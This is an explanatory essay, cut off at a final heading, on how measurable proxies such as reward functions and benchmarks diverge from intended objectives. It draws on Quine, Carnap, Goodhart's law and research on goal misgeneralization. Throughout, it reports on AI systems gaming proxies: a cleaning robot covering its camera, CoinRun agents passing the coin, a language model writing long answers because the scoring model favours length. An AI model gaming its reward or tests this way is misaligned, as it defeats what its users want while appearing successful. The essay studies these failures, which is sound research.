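# Specifying Objectives by Measurable Proxies: When a Correct Measure Misses the Meaning

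## What is the difference between a proxy being true of an outcome and meaning it?

People who build or use an AI system want it to produce some outcome, such as a clean room, a correct answer, or a working program. To train or test the system, they need something a computer can check, so they choose a measurement to stand in for that outcome. The measurement may be correct in every case anyone checks and still measure something else. Philosophers of language have studied this kind of mismatch for more than a century, mostly in words, and their terms for it apply to machines with little change.

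The *objective* is what the designer or user wants the system to bring about, as they mean it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity or test that they use in its place. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, the proxy is a *reward function*, which gives a number to each state or outcome. Designers train or build the system to maximize that number. In a test or benchmark, the proxy is an *evaluation target*, the condition that counts as success. When the objective is a repaired program, for instance, a programming benchmark might count the repair as successful if the program passes a fixed set of automatic tests.

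Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated the difficulty in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office. If its designers reward it for achieving an environment free of messes, the robot might disable its vision so that it finds none, cover messes with material it can't see through, or hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new ones. Amodei and colleagues classed these behaviours as reward hacking, meaning that the robot scores well on the proxy in a way that defeats the objective.

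In a simplified version of that robot, the objective is a clean room and the proxy is a camera that reports no dirt. The reward function might pay one point for every minute in which the camera reports no dirt, and the evaluation target might be a report of no dirt at the end of a trial. The phrase "free of messes" describes the objective well enough, but the robot's reward depends on the camera's output, which is not the same thing as the state of the floor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, explains that training improves the policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions, against the reward the designer implemented, regardless of what the designer had in mind. Its examples include a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task, and a language model that writes long explanations because the model that scores its answers associates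 length with quality.

### Same things, different meanings

When the camera works, the rooms it passes are the clean rooms. Does it matter, then, that the designer wrote down one description and meant the other? The American philosopher W. V. Quine supplied the classic example for thinking about this. A general term, such as "red" or "biped", is true of some things and false of others, and Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, calls the class of everything it is true of the term's *extension*. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", he adds, are "perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning". If every animal with a heart also has a kidney, and the other way round, then a complete list of the first kind of creature is a complete list of the second. Yet one phrase is about a pump and the other about a filter. (The "perhaps" leaves the biology open. The example only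 needs the two classes to coincide, whether or not they do so exactly in nature.)

In *On Sense and Reference*, the German logician Gottlob Frege drew a parallel distinction for names. The *reference* of an expression is the thing it picks out, and its *sense* contains the way it presents that thing. "Evening star" and "morning star" have the same reference, the planet Venus, but different senses. Similarly, if three lines *a*, *b* and *c* cross at a single point, "the intersection of *a* and *b*" and "the intersection of *b* and *c*" pick out the same point but present it in different ways, so learning that they coincide is informative.

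Quine uses the same pair of names to test for a difference in meaning. Astronomers had to observe the sky to establish that the evening star is the morning star. If the two names had the same meaning, reflecting on the meanings would have been enough. The same test applies to the robot. An engineer has to look at the floor to check the camera's reports, because the two could disagree. If a proxy needs checking against its objective, the two differ in meaning, even if every check succeeds.

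A proxy can be true of an outcome without meaning what the designer meant, because truth relates a description to an outcome, while meaning belongs to the description. Aristotle held that a man is essentially rational and only accidentally two-legged. On the modern view that Quine sets beside Aristotle's, rationality may belong to the meaning of the word "man" and two-leggedness to the meaning of "biped", but it makes no sense to ask which is essential to an individual who is both. Similarly, inspecting a room with a spotless floor can't show whether it is "really" a clean room or "really" a room that the camera passes, since both descriptions are true of it.

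### Plato's featherless biped

An old story shows how a definition can cover exactly the right things for a while. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (translated by R. D. Hicks, 1925), relates that Plato defined man as a featherless two-legged animal and was applauded for it. The Cynic philosopher Diogenes of Sinope plucked a fowl, carried it into the lecture room and announced, "Here is Plato's man." The clause "having broad nails" was then added to the definition. The blog post *A Joke in Diogenes Laertius* (2007) traces the definition to a passage in Plato's dialogue *Statesman*. It is uncertain whether the scene took place, and Pappas (2016), in *Socrates, Cynics and Flat-Nailed, Featherless Bipeds*, retells it with the proviso "assuming it's true".

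Whether or not the story is true, it is a good model of a failing proxy. Birds have two legs and feathers, and the other familiar animals have more legs, so an Athenian who applied the definition to every creature in the city would have sorted them all correctly. The applause was therefore reasonable. Diogenes had to make his counterexample by plucking an ordinary chicken until it met the definition. The clause about nails excludes plucked fowls, but the definition still doesn't describe what being human consists in.

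### Intension: a verdict for every situation

Accounting for the plucked chicken requires a concept that covers cases nobody has met yet. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap provided one in *Meaning and Necessity*, where he gives every expression an extension and an *intension* (spelled with an s, and unrelated to what someone intends). The extension of a predicate is the class of individuals it applies to, and its intension is the property it expresses. Two predicates have the same extension if they apply to the same individuals, but they have the same intension only if this follows from the rules of the language, without any appeal to facts.

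Carnap introduced state-descriptions to make "without any appeal to facts" exact. A state-description contains, for every atomic sentence of a language (one with no smaller sentences inside it), either that sentence or its negation, so it completely describes one way things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that the rules of the language fix the intension, and the intension together with the one true state-description fixes the extension. Finding the extension may therefore take investigation. For example, whether Walter Scott belongs to the class of human beings depends on facts about Scott as well as on what the word "human" means.

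Carnap allowed that one could treat an intension as a function on state-descriptions. Later philosophers made this the standard picture, in which an intension takes a possible situation and returns the extension in that situation. David Lewis, who credited the idea to Carnap, described the input in *'Tensions* as an "index", made up of a possible world, a time, a speaker and whatever else besides meaning might affect the extension. The time matters for the robot because a room that is clean at noon may be filthy by one o'clock.

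The extension of a sentence such as "the room is clean" is its truth or falsity in a given situation, so we can write out the robot's objective and its proxy side by side. Suppose that only two facts can vary, whether there is dirt on the floor and whether a cloth covers the camera lens, and that a covered camera reports no dirt.

| Floor | Lens | "The room is clean" | "The camera reports no dirt" |
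|---|---|---|---|
| no dirt | open | true | true |
| dirt | open | false | false |
| no dirt | cloth over it | true | true |
| dirt | cloth over it | false | true |

Each of the two right-hand columns is an intension, at least for this miniature world. They differ only in the last row. As long as no cloth comes near the lens, every situation that arises falls in the first two rows, and no one can tell the proxy from the objective by looking at the camera's record, however long it is.

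### Two uses of "extensional definition"

Readers may have met the words "extension" and "intension" in another sense on internet forums about AI. Yudkowsky (2008), in the widely linked forum post *Extensions and Intensions*, says that an extensional definition points to examples, as adults do when they teach children "red" with a stop sign, a red shirt or blood from a cut, while an intensional definition uses other words. Commenters objected that an extensional definition is a complete list of the things a word applies to, and that pointing to a few of them is an *ostensive* definition. One commenter illustrated the difference by treating the examples as a complete list, which would make red the set containing some stop sign, some guy, some traffic light and so on. The examples are useless as a complete list because they teach something only to a learner who generalizes beyond them.

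Both uses still appear on the forums. Below, the extension of an expression is always the full set of things or outcomes it is true of, and *ostensive definition* means fixing a concept by showing examples and leaving the learner to generalize. Writers also differ, though less, over "intension". For Yudkowsky, the intension of his concept "tiger" is a pattern in his brain that sorts what he sees into tigers and everything else. Carnap's intensions are objective rather than mental, and "intension" has Carnap's sense here.

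The post's main observation holds under either vocabulary. If someone points at a single tiger, the listener may think they mean "dangerous animal", "male tiger" or "yellow thing". Words alone can also mislead, since "dangerous yellow-black striped animal" might make a listener think of giant hornets. Yudkowsky compares definitions to treasure maps, which lead to a concept but don't contain it. A designer who trains a system on labelled examples has the same problem as the person pointing at the tiger.

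### Four grades of agreement

How closely a proxy agrees with its objective depends on which situations we count. Let *o*(*w*) be the objective's value in situation *w*, and let *p*(*w*) be the proxy's. A proxy is *extensionally correct* on a set of situations if *p*(*w*) = *o*(*w*) for every *w* in that set. Any claim that a proxy is extensionally correct therefore has to specify the set.

The easiest standard for a proxy to meet is agreement with the outcome in observed cases. Suppose an engineer runs the robot in fifty rooms, inspects each floor by hand, and finds that the camera was right every time. The scores from those runs are accurate, and she has some reason to expect the same in similar rooms. Plato's definition of a human as a featherless biped also fit the observed cases until Diogenes produced a plucked chicken.

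The next kind of agreement covers all actual cases, including every room the robot will ever work in, inspected or not. Having a heart and having kidneys agree in this way, if the biology holds. The robot's proxy might too, if nothing ever blocks the lens or otherwise fools the camera. Its owner could then fairly say that she needs nothing more, since she wanted clean rooms and the score tracks them exactly. But she cannot check this in advance, and the robot's own behaviour helps determine which possible cases become actual. If it learns to drape a cloth over its lens, it makes the last row of the table an actual case, just as Diogenes produced an actual featherless biped that was not human by plucking a chicken.

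Agreement in all possible cases is sameness of intension, and the robot's proxy fails this test because even one row of disagreement rules it out. If a proxy did pass, nothing the robot could do would produce a false report of a clean room. But that guarantee depends on which possibilities are listed. If the table left out the lens column, the camera would agree with the floor in every remaining row. A list can also include combinations that are impossible. Quine objected that Carnap's state-descriptions work only if the atomic sentences are independent of one another. If "John is a bachelor" and "John is married" are both atomic, some state-description will make John a married bachelor, and a truth about the meaning of "bachelor" will look like a matter of fact. Carnap later proposed "meaning postulates", rules that exclude such combinations. For an engineer, the possibilities that matter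 most are probably those that the robot, or an accident, could bring about, which are far fewer than the logician's but still far too many for anyone to write out.

The last grade is agreement in meaning. Expressions that mean the same thing apply in the same possible cases, so the robot's proxy, which failed on some of those cases, cannot mean the same thing as the outcome. The proxy also mentions a camera, and rooms were clean or dirty long before there were cameras. Whether meaning requires more than agreement in every possible case is a harder question. "Equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" apply to the same figures, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* remarks, their meanings clearly differ. Philosophers call a difference that remains despite agreement in every possible case *hyperintensional*.

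Quine thought that nobody had a clear standard for when two expressions are synonymous, and that explaining synonymy through statements whose denial is self-contradictory only replaced one unclear idea with another. If "possible" just means "free of contradiction", then "all possible cases" is somewhat suspect too. These doubts make it hard to say exactly what "clean" means, but they don't justify defining it by what the camera sees. A designer with no theory of meaning can see that a cloth over the lens leaves the floor as dirty as it was.

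## Why is a proxy that fits every observed case not enough?

A proxy that fits every observed case has been checked only against outcomes that have already happened. To choose an action, a system has to compare possible outcomes, most of which will never happen. A reward function gives each of these a number, whether or not anyone has compared that number with what the designer wants. A system that picks the outcome with the highest number therefore relies on the proxy in cases nobody has checked.

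Suppose a clean room is worth 10 to the owner of a cleaning robot, and the reward function gives 10 when the camera detects no dirt. Cleaning the room subtracts 5 from both the owner's value and the reward, for time and battery charge, and covering the camera with a cloth subtracts 1 from both.

| Action | Camera reading | Floor | Score on the proxy | Score on the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
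| Clean the room | no dirt | clean | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Cover the camera | no dirt | dirty | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Do nothing | dirt | dirty | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot always either cleaned or did nothing in the engineer's fifty rooms, so the two scales agreed every time. If the robot now takes the action with the highest proxy score, it covers the camera, which scores 9, instead of cleaning, which scores 5. This outcome scores −1 on the owner's scale, so the owner is worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

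The result also depends on how much effort each action takes. If the effort of covering the camera subtracted 6 points, covering it would score 4 and the robot would clean. The reward function would still overvalue covering the camera, but the robot's behavior wouldn't show it. An owner whose robot has cleaned reliably for a year therefore can't tell whether its reward function is right or whether cloths are hard for it to reach. A replacement with better hands and the same reward function might cover its camera on the first day.

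It makes little difference whether the robot plans ahead or learns by trial and error. A planner calculates the 9 in advance, while a learner discovers it when a cloth happens to fall over the lens and the reward comes with little effort. Training then makes covering the lens more likely. A learner that never explores that far will keep cleaning, but only because its experience is limited.

### Wanting under one description

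Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta. Jocasta was his mother, but it is false that he wanted to marry his mother. But "Oedipus married Jocasta" stays true if we replace her name with "his mother". Philosophers call the position after "wanted" an *opaque context* because swapping expressions that refer to the same thing there can turn a true sentence into a false one.

"The owner wants a clean room" has the same structure. Even if the camera classifies all the clean rooms, and only those, as clean, it doesn't follow that she wants a room the camera classifies as clean. A designer who writes the camera reading into the reward function still substitutes the second goal for the first.

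Oedipus went wrong because he didn't know who Jocasta was, but a robot could have a perfect model of floors and cameras and still maximize the reading. To decide which description of what it seeks is correct, we need a test of what an agent intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes one. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one example, which resembles the story of Oedipus, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he believed they were two different people.

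To apply the test to the robot, we first guarantee a dirt-free reading whatever it does. Doing nothing then scores 10 and cleaning scores 5, so the robot stops cleaning. Next, we guarantee a clean floor instead, but leave a smudge on the lens that the camera reports as dirt. Doing nothing now scores 0, so the robot still reaches for the cloth. By this test, the robot seeks the reading rather than a clean floor. An observer can learn this without opening the robot, but only by staging a case in which the reading doesn't match the state of the floor.

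### Distinctions and definitions

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong describes the same problem for learned concepts in the forum post *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* Let *E* be the environment, the collection of objects we expect to meet, and let *S* be some examples within it. In an ostensive definition, a learner generalizes from the examples to a natural category *S<sub>E</sub>*, such as all the dogs in *E*. A *distinction* is only a function on *E* that returns 1 for members of the category and 0 for everything else. Each category has exactly one such function, but many different procedures compute it, and some of them have nothing to do with what makes a dog a dog.

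In an environment *E* where all the dogs are small and black and nothing else is, the rule "small and black" identifies dogs without error. Suppose a person who has seen only *E* moves to a larger environment *E*′, which also contains white poodles and small black rocks. If they extend the original examples, they will probably arrive at the ordinary concept of a dog, but if they extend the rule, they will count the rocks as dogs and exclude the poodles. The rule is extensionally correct on *E*, but that doesn't constrain how it classifies things in the rest of *E*′.

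In Armstrong's reading, Plato revised his definition of a human as a "featherless biped" as soon as he saw the plucked fowl, without asking whether the bird might be human. He must therefore have already understood "human" in some other way, and his definition only served to tell humans apart from the other things found around Athens. Armstrong's second example is a nail factory whose output is measured by weight. This measure separates productive factories from idle ones well enough while they all make ordinary nails. Once weight becomes the target, managers can make each nail heavier, which does nothing for the people who buy nails. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail when people aim at it. Like the robot with its cloth, the managers themselves create conditions in which the measure no longer works.

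The post also claims that the order in which a learner extends a category matters. A learner that goes straight from small black dogs to all animals may arrive at the category "dogs". But if it first meets an environment with wolves and Saint Bernards and includes the wolves, extending that category to all animals could yield "dogs and wolves". A commenter on the post found the claim plausible in general but not for dogs, and couldn't think of a more convincing case. The doubt seems fair, since a learner that still had the original examples could later exclude the wolves. Order should matter most when a learner treats its own earlier generalizations as new examples, as when developers retrain a system on labels it produced.

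### Grue and quus

Armstrong assumes, as he notes himself, that the examples have one natural extension. Two well-known puzzles show how little the examples contribute to that.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a chosen date, say the end of 2030, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so both descriptions fit all the observed cases. But they imply different colors for the first new emerald examined in 2031, which would be blue if all emeralds are grue.

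Saul Kripke, in his reading of Wittgenstein, applied the puzzle to meaning. Suppose a woman who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. On that reading, she should have answered 5. Her earlier answers fit both addition and quus, so they can't show which one she meant.

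A designer who trains a system on examples faces both Goodman's puzzle, about what the evidence supports, and Kripke's, about what somebody meant. The number of rules that fit the record perfectly doubles with each yes-or-no situation left unobserved. With twenty unobserved, there are 2<sup>20</sup> such rules, just over a million, and any two of them differ in at least one of those twenty situations.

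### Many rewards behind the same behaviour

The same problem can be stated precisely in reward learning, where a system infers a reward function from data, such as an expert's demonstrations, because writing one by hand is too hard. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that even with unlimited data, several reward functions often fit equally well, so the reward is only *partially identifiable*. For each common kind of data, they work out which changes to a reward function cannot be detected from that data.

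One such change is *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states where the task ends. For every move from a state *s* to a state *s*′, add to the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Take three states of a floor: dirty, swept and clean. The task ends when the floor is clean. Let γ = 0.9, and set Φ to 10 for the swept floor and 0 for the other two.

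| Move | Original reward | F | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| dirty → swept (sweep) | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| swept → clean (mop) | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| dirty → clean (quick wipe) | 8 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 8 |
| swept → swept (wait) | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |

The two reward columns look like different objectives, but they give the same total for each of the following runs from the dirty floor. The original rewards finishing with a clean floor, while the new one rewards sweeping and gives nothing for the mopping that finishes the job. Sweeping and then mopping earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 on the original and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 on the new one. The quick wipe earns 8 on both. Sweeping and then waiting forever earns 0 on the original. On the new one it earns 9 for the sweeping, minus 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which adds up to 9, so the total is also 0.

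This happens because the potentials cancel. Each step adds a discounted potential that the next step subtracts, so over a full run only −Φ of the starting state remains. That term is the same for every plan that begins there, so potential shaping never changes which plan is best, in this environment or any other. The robot in the right-hand column would therefore behave the same, even though a reader might worry that it doesn't care whether the floor gets clean.

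A more harmful ambiguity arises because demonstrations leave the reward open for moves the demonstrator couldn't make. If the training rooms contained no cloths, a learned reward of 9 for covering the camera fits the demonstrations as well as a reward of −1. Ambiguity can also cause harm when only the odds of an outcome change. Suppose that mopping leaves the floor clean half the time and streaky half the time. A reward of 10 for clean and 0 for streaky averages 5, and so does a reward of 0 for clean and 10 for streaky, so an expert who maximizes either will behave the same way. In a house where mopping leaves the floor clean nine times in ten, mopping averages 9 under the first reward and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that, like these, depend on the state an action leads to. For a broad class of data, wherever an action's consequences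 change between training and use, the learned reward could give that action any average value.

They also point out that most of this ambiguity is harmless if the environment stays fixed and the only aim is to compute the best policy for it. This limits the argument, because a lot of engineering meets those conditions. But the ambiguity still matters when someone trains a robot in a simulator and sells it to households, because the environment changes.

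Adding a different kind of data can rule out more proxies, because two sources may leave different ambiguities. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with spoken-style instructions, since either alone leaves a robot's reward ambiguous. A language model infers from the instruction which features of the scene matter, and uses the demonstration to clarify the instruction when it is vague.

### The coin at the end of the level

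A system can also go wrong when its reward function is right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes *goal misspecification*, in which the training objective doesn't capture what people want, from *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns a goal that looks right in training but is wrong in use. In the second case, the training runs act as an ostensive definition, or definition by example. The system sees only a sample of the reward function's values and generalizes from it in its own way.

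The standard demonstration is from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks from scratch on arcade-style games. In one game, CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training, but the researchers moved it to a random accessible place for testing. The trained agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

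An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) supplied a baseline in *CoinRun*, which repeated the experiment to test a proprietary remedy. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude policy that only cycled through moves to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come entirely from avoiding monsters and pits. In one recorded level, the trained agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it.

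The training levels fit "get the coin", "go to the wall at the end" and "keep moving right" equally well. To tell the last two apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. Two parts of the same system had generalized from the same examples in different ways, neither of them based on the coin.

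Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. The problem may therefore be easy to fix, at least for people who already know which coincidence in the training levels to remove.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study how many training levels must separate the intended goal from a rival. Their first theorem rests on simple arithmetic. If scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels separate the two goals, an agent that always pursues the rival goal loses at most 0.01 on average. A training process that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may well produce this agent, which can fail badly if most levels in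 later use separate the goals. In one maze experiment, a simulated mouse had to find cheese that usually lay in one corner. Ordinary training produced mice that headed for the corner when fewer than about 10% of the levels separated the goals. In a second maze, where the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough to avoid the rival goal.

Their alternative trains on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, which tend to be the separating ones. In the corner maze, every version they tried generalized correctly at 1%. In a third, more complicated maze, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimates of the best achievable score were poor. The method also assumes that the reward is reliable in the separating levels. This is true for the cheese but not for the camera robot, whose reward function rewards the cloth in exactly the rooms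 that would expose the mistake.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a more abstract result. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both recommend the same best behaviour under all the conditions used in training. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and never makes a mistake. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" both score perfectly, and they differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. The paper proves that if a training method might return *any* agent that performs perfectly in an ambiguous environment, it might return one that competently pursues the unintended goal elsewhere. The lemma shows that this can happen but gives no probability, and real training methods strongly favour some of these agents over others.

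*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes training on a family of proxies, each with its own data and its own threshold for acceptable error, and then testing the system on proxies not used in training. This is a stricter test than using new examples of a proxy from training. It still depends on which proxies are chosen, since a dozen measures that rely on the same camera would all fail to catch the cloth.

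### Does simplicity pick out the right rule?

One might object that no sensible learner would settle on grue or quus, because they are contrived, while green and plus are simple. If learning systems prefer simple rules or natural categories, the many rivals that fit the observed cases shouldn't be a problem.

Goodman argued that what looks simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Let "bleen" be the reverse of "grue", so that it means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with these two words would find "green" contrived, because in their terms it means grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman's solution was that we rely on predicates with a long history of successful predictions. People share that history, but a network gets only as much of it as its design and training data provide.

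Networks may favour rules that people find simple, but in the experiments this preference often worked against the designers. Running to the right takes less machinery than recognizing a coin, and Armstrong and colleagues attribute such failures to systems choosing the simplest goal that fits the data. Langosco and colleagues likewise expect the goals a system wrongly learns to be easier to learn than the intended ones. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape are both natural categories, and nothing in training indicated which one mattered. A preference for natural categories rules out grue, but it doesn't determine whether a system learns to pursue the coin or the right-hand end, or a clean floor or a dirt-free reading.

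In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in a book chapter whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard objected that a superintelligent machine would recognize expressions better than any person does and wouldn't be fooled by something so crude. Yudkowsky (2006), in the e-mail *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that the machine would look "fooled" only to people who had the intended category in mind. He argued that a machine early in its development can't make molecular smiles, so its trainers never get to tell it that such smiles don't count, and by the time it can make them, it is too late to correct it.

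Yudkowsky is right that we can't infer from a recognizer's accuracy on human faces, however high, how it will classify objects that no trainer has shown it. He had less basis for saying that Hibbard's plan *would* destroy the world, because a rule that nobody has tested on molecular pictures might also reject them. He also gave too little attention to Hibbard's later version, in which the machine keeps learning to recognize people and their happiness, guided by whether the people it currently recognizes agree. Continued correction does allow new cases to be checked, and it works as long as it arrives before the outcome becomes irreversible and the machine still recognizes the right beings to ask.

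A more promising appeal to natural structure looks at human values. People care about far more than their actions reveal, so a learner has to predict the rest from a small sample. Paul de Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem and argues that it can be solved because human values have a rational structure in which some values help to predict others. A learner who knew that the owner wants a clean floor because her baby crawls on it could infer, without seeing an example, that a cloth over the camera would not help her. That would rule out many rivals that simplicity does not. But the system would have to model the owner's reasons, and its designer would have to make it maximize the fulfillment of her wishes rather than the camera's reading.

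## When does maximizing a proxy lower the value it stands for?

A proxy can differ from its objective without causing harm. Schools judge learning by test scores, and many people judge their health by step counts. Neither measure is the same as the thing it stands for, yet both can do some good. The cleaning robot's faulty reward function did its owner no harm as long as covering the camera took more effort than cleaning. The harm depends on how maximizing the proxy affects the things the proxy leaves out.

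### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law, which the nail factory illustrated, is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. His original claim was narrower than the popular version. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that now go by his name.

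The mildest kind is *regressional*. Suppose a measure equals the goal plus random noise. Choosing the options with the highest scores then selects partly for merit and partly for lucky noise. This happens with any inexact measure. If merit and noise are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally spread, an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. Raising the score therefore still raises the goal, but by less than the score suggests. The proxy fails even the easiest grade of agreement because it is slightly off in the observed cases.

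In the *extremal* variant, selecting on the proxy leads to a region where it no longer tracks the goal as it did in the observed cases. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate up to the speed it was designed for but read too low above it, so its readings stop predicting damage in the worst storms. Similarly, a simple curve fitted to ordinary data can be wrong beyond their range if the true curve bends there.

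The *causal* variant can occur without any error about the measure. A teacher who alters the grades in the register raises the measure without teaching the students anything. Planners who choose a site for its wind can build so many windmills there that the wind drops. The measure may have matched the goal in every case that would have arisen if nobody had acted on it, but the intervention creates a new case in which they no longer match, as the robot does with its cloth.

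The *adversarial* variant involves someone else with different goals. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to kill them for the money. An adversary can look for cases where the proxy and the goal differ, so a proxy is safe only if it matches the goal in every case the adversary could bring about.

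If a proxy and an objective agree in all possible cases, maximizing one maximizes the other, even if they differ in meaning. Goodhart's law is therefore about their extensions, the values they take in each case, and the damage comes from situations where those values differ.

### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a common kind of proxy, one that measures only some of what matters. The philosopher Sven Neth restates the model in *Against Proxy Optimization* and examines what it proves.

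A state of the world is a list of *n* numbers, called features, which might measure the well-being of different people or the amounts of happiness and beauty. True utility depends on all *n* features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Each feature has a lower bound. A cost function rises with each feature, and only states whose cost stays within a limit are feasible, so the features can't all increase indefinitely.

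The theorem is that when the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it doesn't include is at its lower bound. To prove this, suppose some omitted feature were still above its bound. Lowering it a little would free some resources without changing the proxy, and we could use them to increase a feature the proxy does include. That would raise the proxy, so it wasn't at its maximum.

Neth's example has two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, both at least 0. True utility is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, and the limit is 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20. Within this limit, true utility is highest at about (3.32, 3.32), where it is about 6.64. The table shows one possible route from (3, 3) to the point where the proxy is highest.

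| Happiness *x* (the proxy) | Beauty *y* | Cost | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

While there is budget to spare, the proxy and true utility rise together. Once the budget runs out, happiness can increase only if beauty decreases, and each unit of beauty lost adds less and less happiness. The last step lowers beauty by a whole unit and raises happiness by 0.08. An observer who checked the proxy only during the first step would have found it reliable.

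Whether maximizing the proxy does harm depends on the starting point. From (3, 3), it lowers the value by 1.75. From (2, 2), which is worth 4, it leads to the same end point but raises the value by 0.25, although a route through (4, 2) would pass through a much better state on the way.

The theorem shows where the unmentioned features end up, but that outcome isn't always bad. Suppose the limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. Spending the whole budget on *y* then also maximizes true utility, because each unit spent on *y* adds twice as much utility as a unit spent on *x*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called *compactness*. It requires that, for any level of true utility, the set of states that reach at least that level and stay within the cost limit, ignoring the lower bounds, is closed and bounded. Moving far enough in any direction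 must then either drop utility below the level or break the limit. They prove that the condition holds exactly when, for every proxy and every level of utility, there is some unmentioned feature such that, if its lower bound is low enough, maximizing the proxy eventually pushes true utility down to that level or below it.

Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the conclusion also depends on how low the bounds are. The example satisfies compactness, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off, because beauty can't fall below 0. If it could fall to −1, the same process would end at a true utility of about 3.29, a loss. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. If we squeeze *x* + *y* into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve, the ranking of states stays the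 same and maximizing the proxy still leads to the same corner, but compactness fails.

He prefers two other conditions. *Minimal balance* holds if, in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. Maximizing the proxy then never reaches the best state. *Actual balance* holds if some unmentioned feature starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that feature at its bound is worse than the starting state. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In the example, minimal balance always holds. Actual balance holds when the starting state is (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but fails when it is (2, 2).

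Actual balance is close to the conclusion it supports, and given the theorem, the last step of the argument takes one line. Designers can use it to ask, for each omitted feature, whether any amount of what they measure could make up for that feature falling as low as it can go. A department that counts publications can answer this question about the significance of its papers without being able to measure significance. The comparison also shows how much better measurement is worth. In the example, maximizing the proxy yields about 2.40 less utility than the best state, so finding and maximizing true utility is worthwhile if doing so uses up less utility than that.

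These results describe where optimization ends, and the theorem does not establish how quickly a system gets there. A system that stops early, or that cannot move resources away from the omitted features, may never reach the point where raising the proxy lowers the value it stands for.

### Almost any two reward functions can be hacked

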